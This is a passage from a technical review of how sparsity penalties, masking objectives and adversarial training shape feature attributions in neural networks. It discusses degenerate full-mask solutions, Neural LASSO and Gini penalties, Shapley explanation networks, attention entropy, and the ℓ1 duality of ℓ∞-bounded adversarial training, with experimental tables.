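| (1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0, 0) | 0.45 | 1.73 | 0 | −1 |
| (1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1) | 0.33 | 0 | 2 | −0.67 |

The first attribution singles out one pixel inside the box, which could be the correct explanation if the object is small. Its ℓ1 loss is nevertheless higher than that of the attribution that ignores the box. This is the opposite of what an ℓ1 sparsity penalty does, because the ℓ1 norm here measures distance from an even target. The cross-entropy loss gives both even attributions a perfect value because it has no term for pixels outside the box.

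The energy loss proposed by Rao and colleagues depends only on the share of the attribution inside the box, so it neither rewards nor penalises evenness there. This matters because boxes usually include some background around the object. On two sets of everyday photographs, PASCAL VOC and MS COCO, they found that networks trained with the energy loss still focused on the object within the box, while the losses that encourage evenness produced coarser heatmaps. The finer detail must therefore come from something other than the energy loss, most likely the task loss and what the networks had learned before.

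The box limits how informative the energy loss is. If the box fills the image, the loss is −1, its best possible value, for every attribution.

### Masks for a fixed model

Degenerate solutions are easier to recognise when the network stays fixed and only the explanation changes. *EXP-CAM* (Suhail, Anand and Sethi, 2025) explains a trained image classifier by finding a mask m with a value of 0 or 1 for each pixel. The method multiplies the image x by the mask, and the loss compares the classifier's internal activations and output for the original and masked images. A small separate network, trained from scratch for each image, produces the mask.

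If the mask is 1 everywhere, the reduced image is identical to the original, so the activations and the output match exactly. This mask therefore solves the matching problem perfectly for any classifier and any image. To exclude it, Suhail and colleagues add an area term, the ℓ1 norm of the mask. Other terms push the mask's values towards 0 or 1, penalise scattered pixels, and require the prediction to stay the same when random noise replaces everything outside the mask.

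Examples from Suhail and colleagues confirm that the full mask is a problem in practice. When they used only the matching terms, the mask covered nearly the whole image. When they removed only the area term, the mask covered the whole object but not the background. With all the terms, one mask for a photograph of a dog kept about 5% of the pixels. They report these results for single images and give no averages.

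The background might disappear even without an area term because one of the loss terms rewards high confidence in the predicted class. Removing distracting background can raise that confidence and so lower the loss. The classifier's confidence was 0.26 for the full photograph of the dog and 0.53 for the 5% that remained.

The same problem arises when the mask covers parts of a language model instead of pixels. Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer*, look for the components of a model that are responsible for a task. They run the model on a normal prompt and on a corrupted one, then mix the activations of each component j:

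$$\tilde A_j = m_j\,A_j^{\text{clean}} + (1-m_j)\,A_j^{\text{corrupt}}.$$

The loss measures how far the resulting output is from the output for the normal prompt. Setting $m_j = 1$ for every component makes this difference zero, so without a penalty the mask would select the entire model. Shao and colleagues add an ℓ1 penalty, the average of the $m_j$, to prevent this.

An ℓ1 penalty suits this problem better than it suits attributions, because a mask has no fixed total, whereas the attributions of F and G have the same ℓ1 norm. Keeping 5 out of 100 pixels gives an ℓ1 norm of 5 and keeping all of them gives 100, so the degenerate solution has the highest penalty. A mask with small values everywhere could still have a low penalty, but Suhail and colleagues prevent this with the term that pushes values towards 0 or 1.

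A fixed model is also a cleaner case because the mask cannot change what the prediction depends on. If F is fixed, an even explanation of F stays uninformative however long training continues. If the model is being trained, F can turn into G, which makes the even attribution correct, and an experimenter who sees only the attribution cannot tell whether this has happened. With a fixed model, a mask that covers everything must come from the loss or the search, unless the model needs the whole input.

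Some methods combine the two settings. *From Attribution to Action* (Hong, Chen and colleagues, 2026 conference paper) alternates between training a mask generator with the classifier fixed and training the classifier with the generator fixed. The generator's main loss rewards a large gap between the classifier's confidence in the correct class on the masked image and its confidence in that class on the part the mask removes.

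A full mask does well on this loss. Suppose the classifier's confidence is 0.98 for the full image and 0.20 for a blank one, a gap of 0.78. A mask that outlines the object might give 0.95 for the object and 0.40 for the background, because the background also contains clues, so the gap would be only 0.55. Hong and colleagues include an ℓ1 penalty on the mask, which counteracts this bias towards full masks.

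In the other half of the cycle, the classifier learns to match its Grad-CAM heatmap to the mask, so a full mask would train it towards even heatmaps. Hong and colleagues use a second ℓ1 penalty in this half, on the heatmaps of blended images, and a consistency term modelled on Li and colleagues'.

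## Experiments that add a sparsity penalty directly

The mask and heatmap methods above combine the ℓ1 penalty with other terms, which makes its effect hard to isolate. Four studies add a sparsity penalty to otherwise ordinary training. Ross and colleagues penalise the ℓ1 norm of input gradients in *The Neural LASSO*, and Erion and colleagues compare such a penalty with one based on the Gini index. *Shapley Explanation Networks* penalises attributions that the network computes as part of each prediction, and a 2025 study of text classifiers penalises attention weights.

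None of the four trains with a consistency constraint, so they show how well a penalty concentrates attributions, but not whether it would also concentrate attributions that consistency training had made diffuse. Li and colleagues did combine an ℓ1 penalty with a consistency term, but they saw no sign of collapse with the consistency term alone, so the tests don't show whether the penalty would prevent one.

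### What the Neural LASSO differentiates

Ross and colleagues include an optional ℓ1 penalty on the network's weights in their loss, alongside the gradient penalty described in the mathematical analysis. They use at most one of these in any model, so their experiments compare the two penalties. The gradient penalty applies to the network's certainty H, the cross-entropy between a uniform guess and the prediction.

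With two classes, this choice is easy to compare with the alternatives. Let p be the predicted probability of one class and z its log-odds. Then

$$\nabla_x H = \left(p-\tfrac12\right)\nabla_x z \qquad\text{and}\qquad \nabla_x p = p(1-p)\,\nabla_x z.$$

At any one input, the gradients of the certainty, the probability and the log-odds differ only by a constant factor. They therefore have the same effective number of features and the same Gini index, except where p is ½ and the certainty gradient is zero.

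During training, however, the factor matters. At p = 0.98 it is 0.02 for the probability and 0.48 for the certainty, while at p = 0.6 it is 0.24 and 0.10. A network can thus lower a penalty on probability gradients by becoming more certain, without using fewer features. A penalty on certainty gradients instead rewards becoming less certain, because its factor is highest where the network is most certain. The incentive to become more certain may explain why penalising the certainty worked better for Ross and colleagues than penalising the probability. It does not explain why penalising the certainty also worked better than penalising the log-odds, whose factor is always 1.

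### Results on six datasets

For the two-class tasks, Ross and colleagues trained small networks with hidden layers of 50 and 30 units and measured performance by AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. For images, they used convolutional networks with six and nine layers and measured accuracy.

| Dataset (number of features) | Performance: no penalty | ℓ1 on weights | ℓ1 on gradients | Effective features: no penalty | ℓ1 on weights | ℓ1 on gradients |
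|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic (49) | 0.943 | 0.961 | 0.994 | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Adult Income (89) | 0.905 | 0.910 | 0.910 | 35 | 15 | 9 |
| Sepsis (47) | 0.708 | 0.816 | 0.827 | 35 | 27 | 20 |
| Newsgroups (5,000) | 0.900 | 0.862 | 0.820 | 4,167 | 269 | 35 |
| MNIST (784) | 99.3% | – | 99.1% | 408 | – | 166 |
| CIFAR-10 (3,072) | 80.9% | – | 79.3% | 1,472 | – | 1,432 |

They report one value per model without error bars, so some of the smaller differences may be chance.

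The penalty worked best on the synthetic data, which Ross and colleagues designed for it. Each input has 49 normally distributed features, and adding 10 to one of six indicator features marks the input's region. The label is the sign of the product of two features, and the region determines which two. No single feature predicts the label, so logistic regression did no better than guessing, with an AUC of 0.498.

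A correct explanation would identify only the two features that matter in the region. The derivative of $x_ax_b$ is $x_b$ with respect to $x_a$, and $x_a$ with respect to $x_b$. For independent normal features, the smaller of these is at least a tenth of the larger about 87% of the time. A network that computed the product exactly would therefore have an effective number of about 1.87, close to the reported 2. The weight penalty only reached 5. The network needs different features in different regions, so it can't set all their weights to zero, but most of the gradients can be zero at any one input.

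The rise is even larger on the sepsis data, from 0.708 to 0.827, where the network predicts which intensive-care patients will die in hospital. However, the network without a penalty had overfitted, and logistic regression already reached 0.809. The weight penalty gives about nine tenths of the same improvement. The sepsis result is therefore good evidence that the network needed some kind of regularisation, but only weak evidence that gradients were the right thing to penalise. The drop in the effective number from 35 to 20 is more specific to the gradient penalty, since the weight penalty only lowered it to 27.

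The newsgroups task is to tell posts in an atheism group from posts in a Christian one by the words they contain. Without a penalty, the effective number was 4,167, far more words than an ordinary post contains, so most of those words must have been absent from the post. Their gradients describe what would happen if somebody added them. Reducing the number to 35 lowered the AUC to 0.820. Ross and colleagues conclude that sparsity is not a useful assumption for this dataset. Many words probably each carry a little evidence, so the network loses information when it ignores most of them. If an explanation has to be this short, the penalised network is still a reasonable choice, because lasso logistic regression with an effective number of 38 scored only 0.798.

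The strength of the penalty may also have contributed. Ross and colleagues set it by the ratio of the cross-entropy to the gradient term at the start of training. The ratio was 1:100 for newsgroups, 1:10 for Adult Income and both image datasets, 1:2 for the synthetic data and 3:4 for sepsis. So on newsgroups, the gradient term apparently started 100 times as large as the cross-entropy. They show no results for weaker penalties on that dataset, so it is unclear how many words the network could have dropped without performing much worse.

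Although the two image datasets had the same ratio, the effective number fell by 59% on MNIST and by less than 3% on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles. A handwritten digit consists of a few strokes on an empty background, whereas the evidence for a dog or a ship covers much of the photograph, and neighbouring pixels carry much the same information. As with the noisy copies in the mathematical analysis, the network loses accuracy if it uses only one pixel from a group of similar ones.

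The penalty did affect the CIFAR-10 network, which lost 1.6 points of accuracy. Ross and colleagues describe its gradients as both smaller and sparser, but sparsity as measured by the effective number rose only very slightly. The penalty may mainly have shrunk the gradients together, which lowers the ℓ1 norm without concentrating them. Concentration may also have changed among the 1,432 remaining features without altering the effective number, which treats all features above the cutoff alike.

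### How the penalised networks behave

In every comparison with both penalties, the weight penalty gave the smaller sum of absolute weights and the gradient penalty gave the smaller effective number of features. On the sepsis data, for example, the sum was 32 with the weight penalty and 360 with the gradient penalty. In the first layer, the weight penalty tended to disconnect whole hidden units, whereas the gradient penalty tended to disconnect whole features. A network with fewer hidden units is smaller, but each remaining unit can still use every feature, so the network's explanations need not be shorter.

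Ross and colleagues also plotted the gradient for several laboratory tests against each test's value. In the gradient-penalised network, the gradient often changed smoothly as the value moved outside the normal range. In the weight-penalised network, it stayed nearly constant and usually kept its sign, even where this made no clinical sense. If both low and high values of a blood test are dangerous, the sign has to change somewhere in between.

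A constraint requiring the same gradients for all patients would therefore favour the clinically worse of these two networks. The gradient penalty does not, because it sums the gradients' sizes at each input separately, without comparing inputs.

The networks trained with the gradient penalty also made less certain predictions, which fits the factor (p − ½) above. If the gradient of the log-odds stays the same, moving p from 0.98 to 0.7 reduces the penalty from 0.48 to 0.20 times that gradient's norm. On the sepsis data, the network was much less certain about patients it expected to survive than about those it expected to die.

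AUC doesn't measure this drop in certainty because it depends only on how the model ranks patients. A doctor who reads the output as a risk of death could still be misled. Ross and colleagues leave open whether the lower certainty is desirable, but note that it may affect how users interpret predictions.

### Expected gradients and the Gini penalty

Erion and colleagues changed both the attribution and the measure of sparsity. Their attribution, expected gradients, replaces the single baseline of integrated gradients with random examples x′ from the dataset D:

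$$\mathrm{EG}_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D,\ \alpha\sim U(0,1)}\left[(x_i-x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\right].$$

A black pixel never gets any attribution when a black image is the only baseline, because its distance from the baseline is zero. Averaging over real images as baselines avoids this and keeps the advantage over plain gradients where the function is flat. For example, $f(x) = 1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$ has a gradient of 0 at x = 2. If half of the baseline examples have x′ = 0 and the other half have x′ = 2, the expected gradient is ½, which equals the output at x = 2 (1) minus the average output over the baselines (½).

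In the journal version of the study, Erion, Janizek, Sturmfels and their co-authors tested how quickly a network trained with each attribution method stopped relying on one of two correlated features. Expected gradients had the shortest convergence time, 0.150, compared with 0.250 for plain gradients and 0.989 for integrated gradients.

Erion and colleagues' sparsity experiment uses health records from about 13,000 people, with 35 measurements coded as 118 features, to predict who is still alive ten years later. They trained the network on 100 people, used another 100 to choose the penalty's strength, and tested it on everyone else. They repeated this 200 times with new random samples. With fewer training examples than features, a network can easily fit accidental patterns, so reducing the number of features is likely to help.

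The main method rewards a high Gini index of the expected gradients. It predicted better and gave more concentrated attributions than every alternative except a mixed penalty. Erion and colleagues show the average AUCs only in a plot, but they list t-statistics. In the table, a positive t-statistic means the main method did better than the alternative, and values above about 2 are unlikely to arise by chance.

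| Alternative | t-statistic for AUC | t-statistic for Gini index |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 22.2 | 45.8 |
| ℓ1 on gradients | 18.3 | 40.0 |
| Gini on gradients | 15.1 | 12.6 |
| ℓ1 on expected gradients | 11.5 | 34.0 |
| ℓ1 on all weights | 4.3 | 16.0 |
| Gini plus ℓ1 on expected gradients | −0.3 | 0.5 |

With 200 repetitions, a t-statistic of 18.3 means that the average advantage was about 1.3 times the standard deviation of the individual differences. The advantage over the ℓ1 penalty on weights was only 0.3 times the standard deviation. A simple penalty on weights therefore came much closer in accuracy than either ℓ1 penalty on attributions. Every repetition used the same pool of people, so the large t-statistics do not show that the ranking would be the same on other data.

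The mathematical analysis predicts this advantage in concentration for attributions that satisfy completeness, because an ℓ1 penalty can fall without concentrating them, whereas the Gini index depends on how a given total is divided. The table also suggests that the measure matters more than the attribution. Compared with ℓ1 on gradients, changing only the measure narrows the gap in the Gini index from 40.0 to 12.6, while changing only the attribution narrows it to 34.0. These differences are only a rough guide, because each t-statistic also depends on how much the results varied.

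However, the test of concentration favours the winning method, because Erion and colleagues evaluated all the networks with the Gini index, which that method maximises. Its better AUC is more independent evidence that the penalty was useful. The results with the mixed penalty indicate that, at least on these data, an ℓ1 term adds no benefit once the Gini term is present.

### Averages over a dataset and single inputs

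As noted earlier, Erion and colleagues compute the Gini index from attributions averaged over the dataset. They do the same for the ℓ1 penalties on attributions, but for the ℓ1 norm it makes no difference whether the averaging comes first:

$$\sum_i \frac1n\sum_{\ell}\big|a_i^{(\ell)}\big| \;=\; \frac1n\sum_{\ell}\sum_i\big|a_i^{(\ell)}\big|.$$

They describe their ℓ1 penalty on gradients as a version of the Neural LASSO that aims for few features overall. But the equation shows that the two penalties are the same, except perhaps for which output the software differentiates. Only the Gini penalty gives a different result when computed from averages.

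This may explain why the two studies reach such different conclusions about ℓ1 gradient penalties. Ross and colleagues count the features for each input, whereas Erion and colleagues measure how concentrated the averages are. A network that relies on a different pair of features for each group of patients would score well on the first measure and badly on the second. The correct explanation of the six-region synthetic data varies in this way, so the averaged Gini penalty would discourage it. Erion and colleagues do not report concentration for individual patients, so their experiment does not show which penalty gives the shortest explanation for one patient.

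### Penalties that spread attributions on purpose

The penalties in *Shapley Explanation Networks* also act on attributions that satisfy completeness, but the network computes them as it makes the prediction. The network consists of small modules, usually with two to four inputs, that replace their inputs by Shapley values. For a module with two inputs, an inner function f and reference values $r_1$ and $r_2$, the value for input 1 is

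$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12\big[f(x_1,r_2)-f(r_1,r_2)\big] + \tfrac12\big[f(x_1,x_2)-f(r_1,x_2)\big].$$

This averages the effect of adding $x_1$ before and after $x_2$. Each layer passes its values to the next, and the prediction is the sum of the last layer's values. The deep version's attributions always add up to the output, though they are not exact Shapley values of the whole network. The attributions are ordinary layer outputs, so training with a penalty on them needs no double backpropagation.

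The study compares an ℓ1 penalty with an ℓ∞ penalty, which depends only on the largest absolute attribution. It tests both on MNIST and two small datasets, Yeast (8 features) and Breast Cancer Wisconsin (30 features). On MNIST, the ℓ1 penalty concentrated attributions on a few key parts of each digit, while the ℓ∞ penalty spread them over more of the image. The study also reports that, in tests that removed the highest-ranked pixels, the penalties made the networks somewhat more robust to missing features. The table gives the results for the two small datasets, averaged over 50 trained networks. The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation of the absolute attributions divided by their mean, so it is 0 when they are all equal. Sparsity is apparently the share of attributions that are zero.

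| Penalty | Yeast: variation | Yeast: accuracy | Breast cancer: variation | Breast cancer: sparsity | Breast cancer: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 1.23 | 59.2% | undefined | 0.841 | 96.0% |
| None | 1.05 | 58.7% | 2.04 | 0.209 | 96.0% |
| ℓ∞ | 0.768 | 59.2% | 1.28 | 0.429 | 95.7% |

If m of d features share the total attribution equally and the rest have none, the coefficient of variation is $\sqrt{d/m-1}$. By this conversion, the Yeast attributions were about as concentrated as an equal split among 3.2 features with the ℓ1 penalty, 3.8 without a penalty and 5.0 with the ℓ∞ penalty. On the breast cancer data, the ℓ∞ penalty raised the equivalent number of features from about 5.8 to 11.4. It also doubled the share of zeros there, which is compatible with the higher number if fewer features had any weight but those that did shared it more evenly.

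The coefficient of variation for ℓ1 is undefined, possibly because the penalty reduced every attribution in some explanations to zero. The coefficient divides by the mean attribution, which would then be zero. Average accuracy still stayed at 96.0%.

The ℓ1 penalty increased concentration even though completeness fixes the sum of the attributions for a given output. This is consistent with the mathematical analysis, because training could change the outputs and remove contributions that opposed each other. The architecture may also have helped. Once a feature's value reaches the reference value in one layer, it stays at zero in all later layers, so the network can produce exact zeros more easily than an ordinary network produces zero gradients.

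The ℓ∞ penalty is meant to protect against tampering with any one sensor, and it protects only against that. If an attacker can alter every sensor by up to the same small amount, F and G are equally vulnerable because their ℓ1 norms are equal.

Relationships between features can be another reason for wanting spread. In a separate experiment, Erion and colleagues predicted how leukaemia cells respond to drugs from the activity of genes. They penalised differences between the attributions of related genes,

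$$\sum_{i,j} W_{ij}\,(\bar a_i-\bar a_j)^2,$$

where $W_{ij}$ is the strength of the known link between genes i and j, and $\bar a_i$ is the average absolute attribution of gene i. An attribution that is even across all genes makes this penalty zero, so it has the same degenerate solution as a consistency constraint. Nevertheless, the penalty improved predictions (t = 3.59 over ten training runs). With the links shuffled at random, there was no significant improvement over an ordinary network (p = 0.23), and the journal version reports the same for a squared penalty on all attributions (p = 0.12). The benefit therefore seems to have come from knowing which genes are related, not from spreading attributions in general, although ten runs could miss a small effect.

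Erion and colleagues also found that the most important genes of the penalised network were significantly associated with over 150 known biological pathways, compared with 2 for the ordinary network. This is weaker evidence, because the count would probably rise even if the predictions did not improve. The penalty gives linked genes similar attributions, and linked genes often belong to the same pathway.

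### An entropy penalty on attention

Many text classifiers contain an attention layer, which gives each word a weight and combines the words' internal vectors in proportion to these weights. The weights are never negative and always sum to 1, so their ℓ1 norm is always 1 and an ℓ1 penalty on them would have no effect.

Nguyen, Mallart and colleagues (2025), in *Regularization, Semi-supervision, and Supervision for a Plausible Attention-Based Explanation*, penalise the entropy of the weights instead. They take the logarithm to base L, the number of words in the text, so that the maximum entropy is 1 for texts of any length. With four words, equal weights have an entropy of 1, and the weights (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01) have an entropy of 0.12.

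The experiments tested the penalty on three datasets in which people had highlighted the words that mattered: pairs of sentences with a logical relation, social media posts that may contain hate speech, and restaurant reviews. Each model was trained three times, and the experiments measured how closely its attention matched the highlighted words, which tests plausibility but not faithfulness.

A weak penalty made the attention more plausible with little loss of accuracy, but the results were very sensitive to its strength. In one example, a pair of sentences about two children on a rug, λ = 0.06 concentrated the attention on a single word in each sentence. One of those words was "rug", but the other was "with", which tells the reader almost nothing. On the same dataset, too strong a penalty also lowered the F-score, a measure of classification performance, from 0.815 to about 0.793. Nguyen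 and colleagues found that training the attention to match a rough map of informative nouns, verbs and adjectives was more stable, although it barely improved plausibility on the hate speech data.

They also trained networks with one, three and five recurrent layers below the attention layer. These layers read the text in both directions and mix information from other words into each word's vector. More layers made plausible attention harder to achieve with every method they tried.

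This mixing also limits what we can infer from concentrated attention. By the time the attention layer weights the vector for "rug", that vector may contain information about the whole sentence. The network could minimise the entropy penalty by putting all its attention on that vector, while its prediction still depended on many other words.

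## Experiments with adversarial training, which penalises the ℓ1 norm indirectly

Researchers developed adversarial training to make networks harder to fool. An attack algorithm alters each training input within a small limit to raise the loss as much as possible, and the network learns from the altered inputs. The loss has no term for explanations, but when the limit applies to each feature separately, the procedure acts much like an ℓ1 penalty on the input gradient, and the resulting networks often have more concentrated attributions.

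### From a bounded change to an ℓ1 norm

Suppose the attack may change every feature by at most ε. Let δ be the list of changes and g the gradient of the task loss L with respect to the input. The link to the ℓ1 norm takes three steps:

1. For a small change, the loss becomes approximately $L(x) + \sum_i g_i\delta_i$.
2. Each term $g_i\delta_i$ is largest when feature i moves by the full ε in the direction of the sign of $g_i$. It then equals $\varepsilon|g_i|$.
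3. Adding up the terms gives

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(x+\delta) \;\approx\; L(x) + \varepsilon\,\|g\|_1.$$

So ε acts as the penalty strength λ, but the penalised gradient differs from the one in the Neural LASSO. With two classes, the loss gradient is the gradient of the log-odds times the probability of the wrong class. That probability is 0.02 when the network assigns 98% to the correct class and 0.4 when it assigns 60%. To first order, a network can therefore lower this penalty by becoming more confident in correct answers, whereas it can lower the Neural LASSO's penalty by becoming less confident.

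For a linear classifier no approximation is necessary. With a label y of 1 or −1, weights w and the logistic loss, the loss under the worst attack is

$$\log\!\Big(1+\exp\big(\varepsilon\|w\|_1 - y\,(w\cdot x)\big)\Big),$$

as Chalasani and colleagues show for a whole family of losses. The ℓ1 norm now sits inside the loss instead of beside it, which reduces the incentive to shrink the whole function. Halving all the weights halves both terms in the exponent. If the classifier still gets the example right under attack, the exponent is negative, and halving it raises the loss.

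The first-order formula can be far off even for a linear model. Suppose the margin y(w·x) is 4, the ℓ1 norm of w is 10 and ε is 0.3. The loss is 0.018 without an attack and 0.313 with one, but the formula gives only 0.072 for the loss under attack, because the logistic loss gets steeper as the margin shrinks.

In a deep network, the gradient of the output also changes as the input is perturbed. The function $x_1 + 1 - \cos(2\pi x_2)$ from the mathematical analysis has zero gradient with respect to $x_2$ wherever $x_2$ is a whole number, so a gradient penalty at those points does not penalise its dependence on $x_2$. An attack from one of those points with ε = 0.3 on $x_2$ alone changes the output by 1.31. Adversarial training can therefore penalise some functions that a gradient penalty misses, but it then no longer penalises the ℓ1 norm of one gradient, and the argument for sparsity is weaker.

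Attack software also has to allow for the curvature, since one step would be enough only if the first-order formula were exact. It usually takes many small steps and moves the input back into the permitted range whenever a step takes it outside, a method known as projected gradient descent. Chalasani and colleagues used 40 steps for ε = 0.3 on MNIST.

### Other limits give other norms

The same reasoning works for any limit on the attack. Limiting the ℓ2 length of the change to the input penalises the ℓ2 norm, and this penalty favours evenly spread explanations.

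Limiting the adversarial change separately within each group of features gives group sparsity. Suppose features 1 and 2 form one group, features 3 and 4 form another, and the change within each group may have an ℓ2 length of at most ε. The worst increase is then ε times the sum of the gradient's ℓ2 norms over the two groups. The gradients (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0) and (0.5, 0, 0.5, 0) both have an ℓ1 norm of 1, but the sums are 0.71 and 1. Training against this attack therefore favours networks that ignore whole groups. This might suit images, where a patch is more meaningful than a pixel, but it again favours even spreading within each group.

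Gong, Dou and Farnia proposed a variant in 2024 under the name norm-regularised adversarial training. According to Lunk and colleagues, it replaces the fixed limit with a penalty, chosen to give the gradient the desired properties. The choice matters a great deal. If the attack can change the input by any amount but pays a cost of $\|\delta\|_2^2/(2\varepsilon)$, its best change is εg and its net gain is

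$$\max_\delta\Big[g\cdot\delta - \frac{\|\delta\|_2^2}{2\varepsilon}\Big] = \frac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\|g\|_2^2.$$

This is the squared gradient penalty, which favours diffuse attributions.

### What happens to weak features in a one-layer model

Chalasani and colleagues' main theorem describes a single training step for a one-layer model. They first shift each feature so that its average is $a_i$ in one class and $-a_i$ in the other, and call $a_i$ the feature's strength. The theorem assumes a convex loss that never falls as the margin shrinks. For a feature that is independent of the others once the label is known, a step changes the size of a nonzero weight on average by at most

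$$c\,\big(a_i\,\mathrm{sign}(w_i) - \varepsilon\big),$$

where c is the average slope of the loss and the learning rate is 1. If the weight has the right sign, it shrinks whenever the feature's strength is below ε. With ε = 0.1, the bound is 0.3c for a feature of strength 0.4 and −0.05c for a feature of strength 0.05. From exactly zero, however, a weight moves by $c\,a_i$ on average, so the weights of weak features tend to hover around zero.

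For a group of features that depend on one another, the theorem bounds only a weighted average of the changes. Its upper bound covers one step rather than the weights at the end of training, so it does not guarantee that strong features keep their weights. It also does not favour one of several equally strong features over the others.

In a one-layer model, a feature with zero weight has an integrated gradient of zero, so sparse weights lead directly to sparse explanations.

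A second theorem connects adversarial training with consistency constraints. Chalasani and colleagues take the integrated gradients of the task loss along the line from the original input to an altered one, and add the largest possible ℓ1 norm of these attributions to the task loss. By completeness, the attributions sum to the change in the loss. In the worst case, every feature moves in the direction that raises the loss, so all the attributions are positive and their ℓ1 norm equals that sum. Adding this norm to the original loss therefore gives exactly the loss under attack.

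For one-layer models, training with this consistency term is therefore the same as adversarial training. This result depends on replacing the stability formula's comparison of two attributions, which share a baseline, with the theorem's single attribution between two inputs. Chalasani and colleagues justify this substitution only by intuition, but the two are equal for a model with a linear output.

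### Better than an ℓ1 penalty on weights

Chalasani and colleagues tested the effect on three image datasets and two tabular datasets, Mushroom (whether a mushroom is edible) and Spambase (whether an email is spam). They trained convolutional networks on the images and logistic regression on the tabular data, then averaged the Gini index of the integrated gradients over the test examples. The table shows the gain in the index over ordinary training, with the loss of accuracy in percentage points in brackets.

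| Dataset | ε | Adversarial training | ℓ1 penalty on weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 0.06 (0.8) | 0.004 (0.4) |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.1 | 0.06 (4.7) | 0.008 (3.4) |
| CIFAR-10 | 1/255 | 0.081 (0.57) | 0.022 (1.51) |
| Mushroom | 0.1 | 0.06 (2.5) | 0.06 (2.6) |
| Spambase | 0.1 | 0.17 (0.9) | 0.15 (0.1) |

On CIFAR-10, adversarial training gave nearly four times the gain for about a third of the accuracy loss. Chalasani and colleagues also varied ε and λ, and report a better trade-off for adversarial training on every dataset they plotted, most clearly on the image datasets. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, DeepSHAP, a fast approximation of SHAP for deep networks, gave similar gains. On those two datasets, adversarial training ran for 100,000 steps and the other two methods for 25,000, which could have affected the comparison.

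The experiments compare adversarial training with an ℓ1 penalty on weights rather than on gradients. In logistic regression, the gradient is the weight vector times a number that depends on the input, so the two penalties nearly coincide, and the results on tabular data are also close. In a deep network they differ, and Ross and colleagues had already found that the weight penalty left more effective features than the gradient penalty. The comparison therefore does not show that adversarial training is better than penalising gradients directly.

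### A limit theorem for two-layer networks

Lunk and colleagues extend the theory to networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units. They add two terms to the task loss, weight decay with strength λ and a variation term multiplied by ε. The variation term is the furthest the output can move towards the wrong label within the attack limit, divided by ε. If the loss is |f(x) − y|, with labels of 0 and 1 and outputs in between, the task loss plus ε times the variation term equals the loss under attack. For other losses, the objective is closely related to adversarial training.

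Their Theorem 1 describes what happens as the number of training examples n and the number of hidden units m grow without limit while ε and λ shrink to zero. The limit ε must shrink more slowly than both $\log^{3/2}(n)/\sqrt n$ and $1/\sqrt m$, and the ratio λ/ε must approach a positive number α. Choosing m = n and λ = ε = $n^{-1/3}$ satisfies these conditions. Then a subsequence of the best networks converges to a function that has the lowest possible expected loss and, among all such functions, minimises

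$$\int \|\nabla f(x)\|_1\, d\mu(x) + \alpha\,[f].$$

Here μ is the distribution of inputs, and [f] is the smallest weight-decay penalty with which an infinitely wide network can represent f. Among equally accurate functions, adversarial training thus favours those with a small average ℓ1 norm, while also taking complexity into account.

Cross-entropy is strictly convex in the output, and the theorem assumes that inputs can occur everywhere in the domain, so at most one function has the lowest expected loss. The limit is that function, whatever its gradients are. Any sparsity at a fixed ε must then come from the trade-off between the penalty and the task loss. The theorem is more informative for losses such as |f(x) − y|, where any output between 0 and 1 is equally good if both labels are equally likely.

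The theorem also makes other assumptions that may not hold in practice. It requires networks that come very close to the optimal value of the objective, which ordinary training does not guarantee. It also covers only two classes and one hidden layer. Lunk and colleagues note that no comparable framework exists for deeper feedforward networks, apart from certain residual ones.

Their experiments cover cases that the proof does not. In a two-dimensional problem with random labels in a central square, ordinary training produced a boundary that oscillated wildly through the square. Adversarial training with a limit on the change to each feature produced a boundary with stretches parallel to the axes, where the gradient has only one nonzero entry. With an ℓ2 limit, the boundary was roughly diagonal.

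The experiments use the Hoyer measure of sparsity, which does not depend on scale. It rescales the ratio of the ℓ1 to the ℓ2 norm so that a list with entries of equal size scores 0 and a list with one nonzero entry scores 1. For two-layer networks that distinguish frogs from ships in CIFAR-10, the score was about 0.12 after ordinary training, with or without weight decay. It rose to 0.20 with adversarial training and 0.22 with the objective from the theorem.

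These values are small. A list of 3,072 independent, normally distributed random numbers, one for each colour value in a CIFAR-10 image, scores about 0.21. The adversarially trained network's gradients were therefore about as concentrated as random noise, and the ordinary network's were more evenly spread than noise.

Lunk and colleagues also measured gradients in deeper networks, using ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10 five times for each ε and existing ResNet50 models for ImageNet. As ε rose, the average ℓ1 norm of the gradient fell and the Hoyer measure rose. The share of entries below a fixed cutoff also rose, but it would do so even if all gradients shrank together. On ImageNet, very few entries were exactly zero even in the adversarially trained network, though most were very small.

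The strongest evidence for the link with the ℓ1 norm comes from changing the attack. When the attack limited the perturbation's ℓ2 norm, adversarial training still affected the gradient's ℓ1 norm, but the Hoyer measure barely changed and even fell as ε grew. Weight decay alone also had almost no effect on the Hoyer measure. Concentration therefore seems to depend on limiting the perturbation of each feature separately, as the duality predicts, rather than on robustness in general.

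### Steadier under noise, less steady relative to the output

*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi, 2026) confirms the gain in sparsity on three image datasets but also reports a drawback. One of the datasets, ImageNette, consists of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes. In each cell of the table, the first number is for ordinary training and the second for adversarial training.

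| Dataset | ε | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Gini: gradient | Gini: integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.1 | 89.9 → 79.9% | 9.5 → 67.7% | 0.54 → 0.74 | 0.77 → 0.83 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 90.9 → 80.5% | 4.8 → 54.3% | 0.49 → 0.68 | 0.61 → 0.71 |
| ImageNette | 1/255 | 96.3 → 70.8% | 1.6 → 12.2% | 0.51 → 0.53 | 0.63 → 0.66 |

For comparison, the absolute values of normally distributed random numbers have a Gini index of about 0.41. On Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, adversarial training moved the gradient's Gini index well away from that value.

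The maps also became steadier when Bhusal and colleagues added random noise to the image without changing the predicted class. The cost appears in a measure called relative output stability, where lower values are better:

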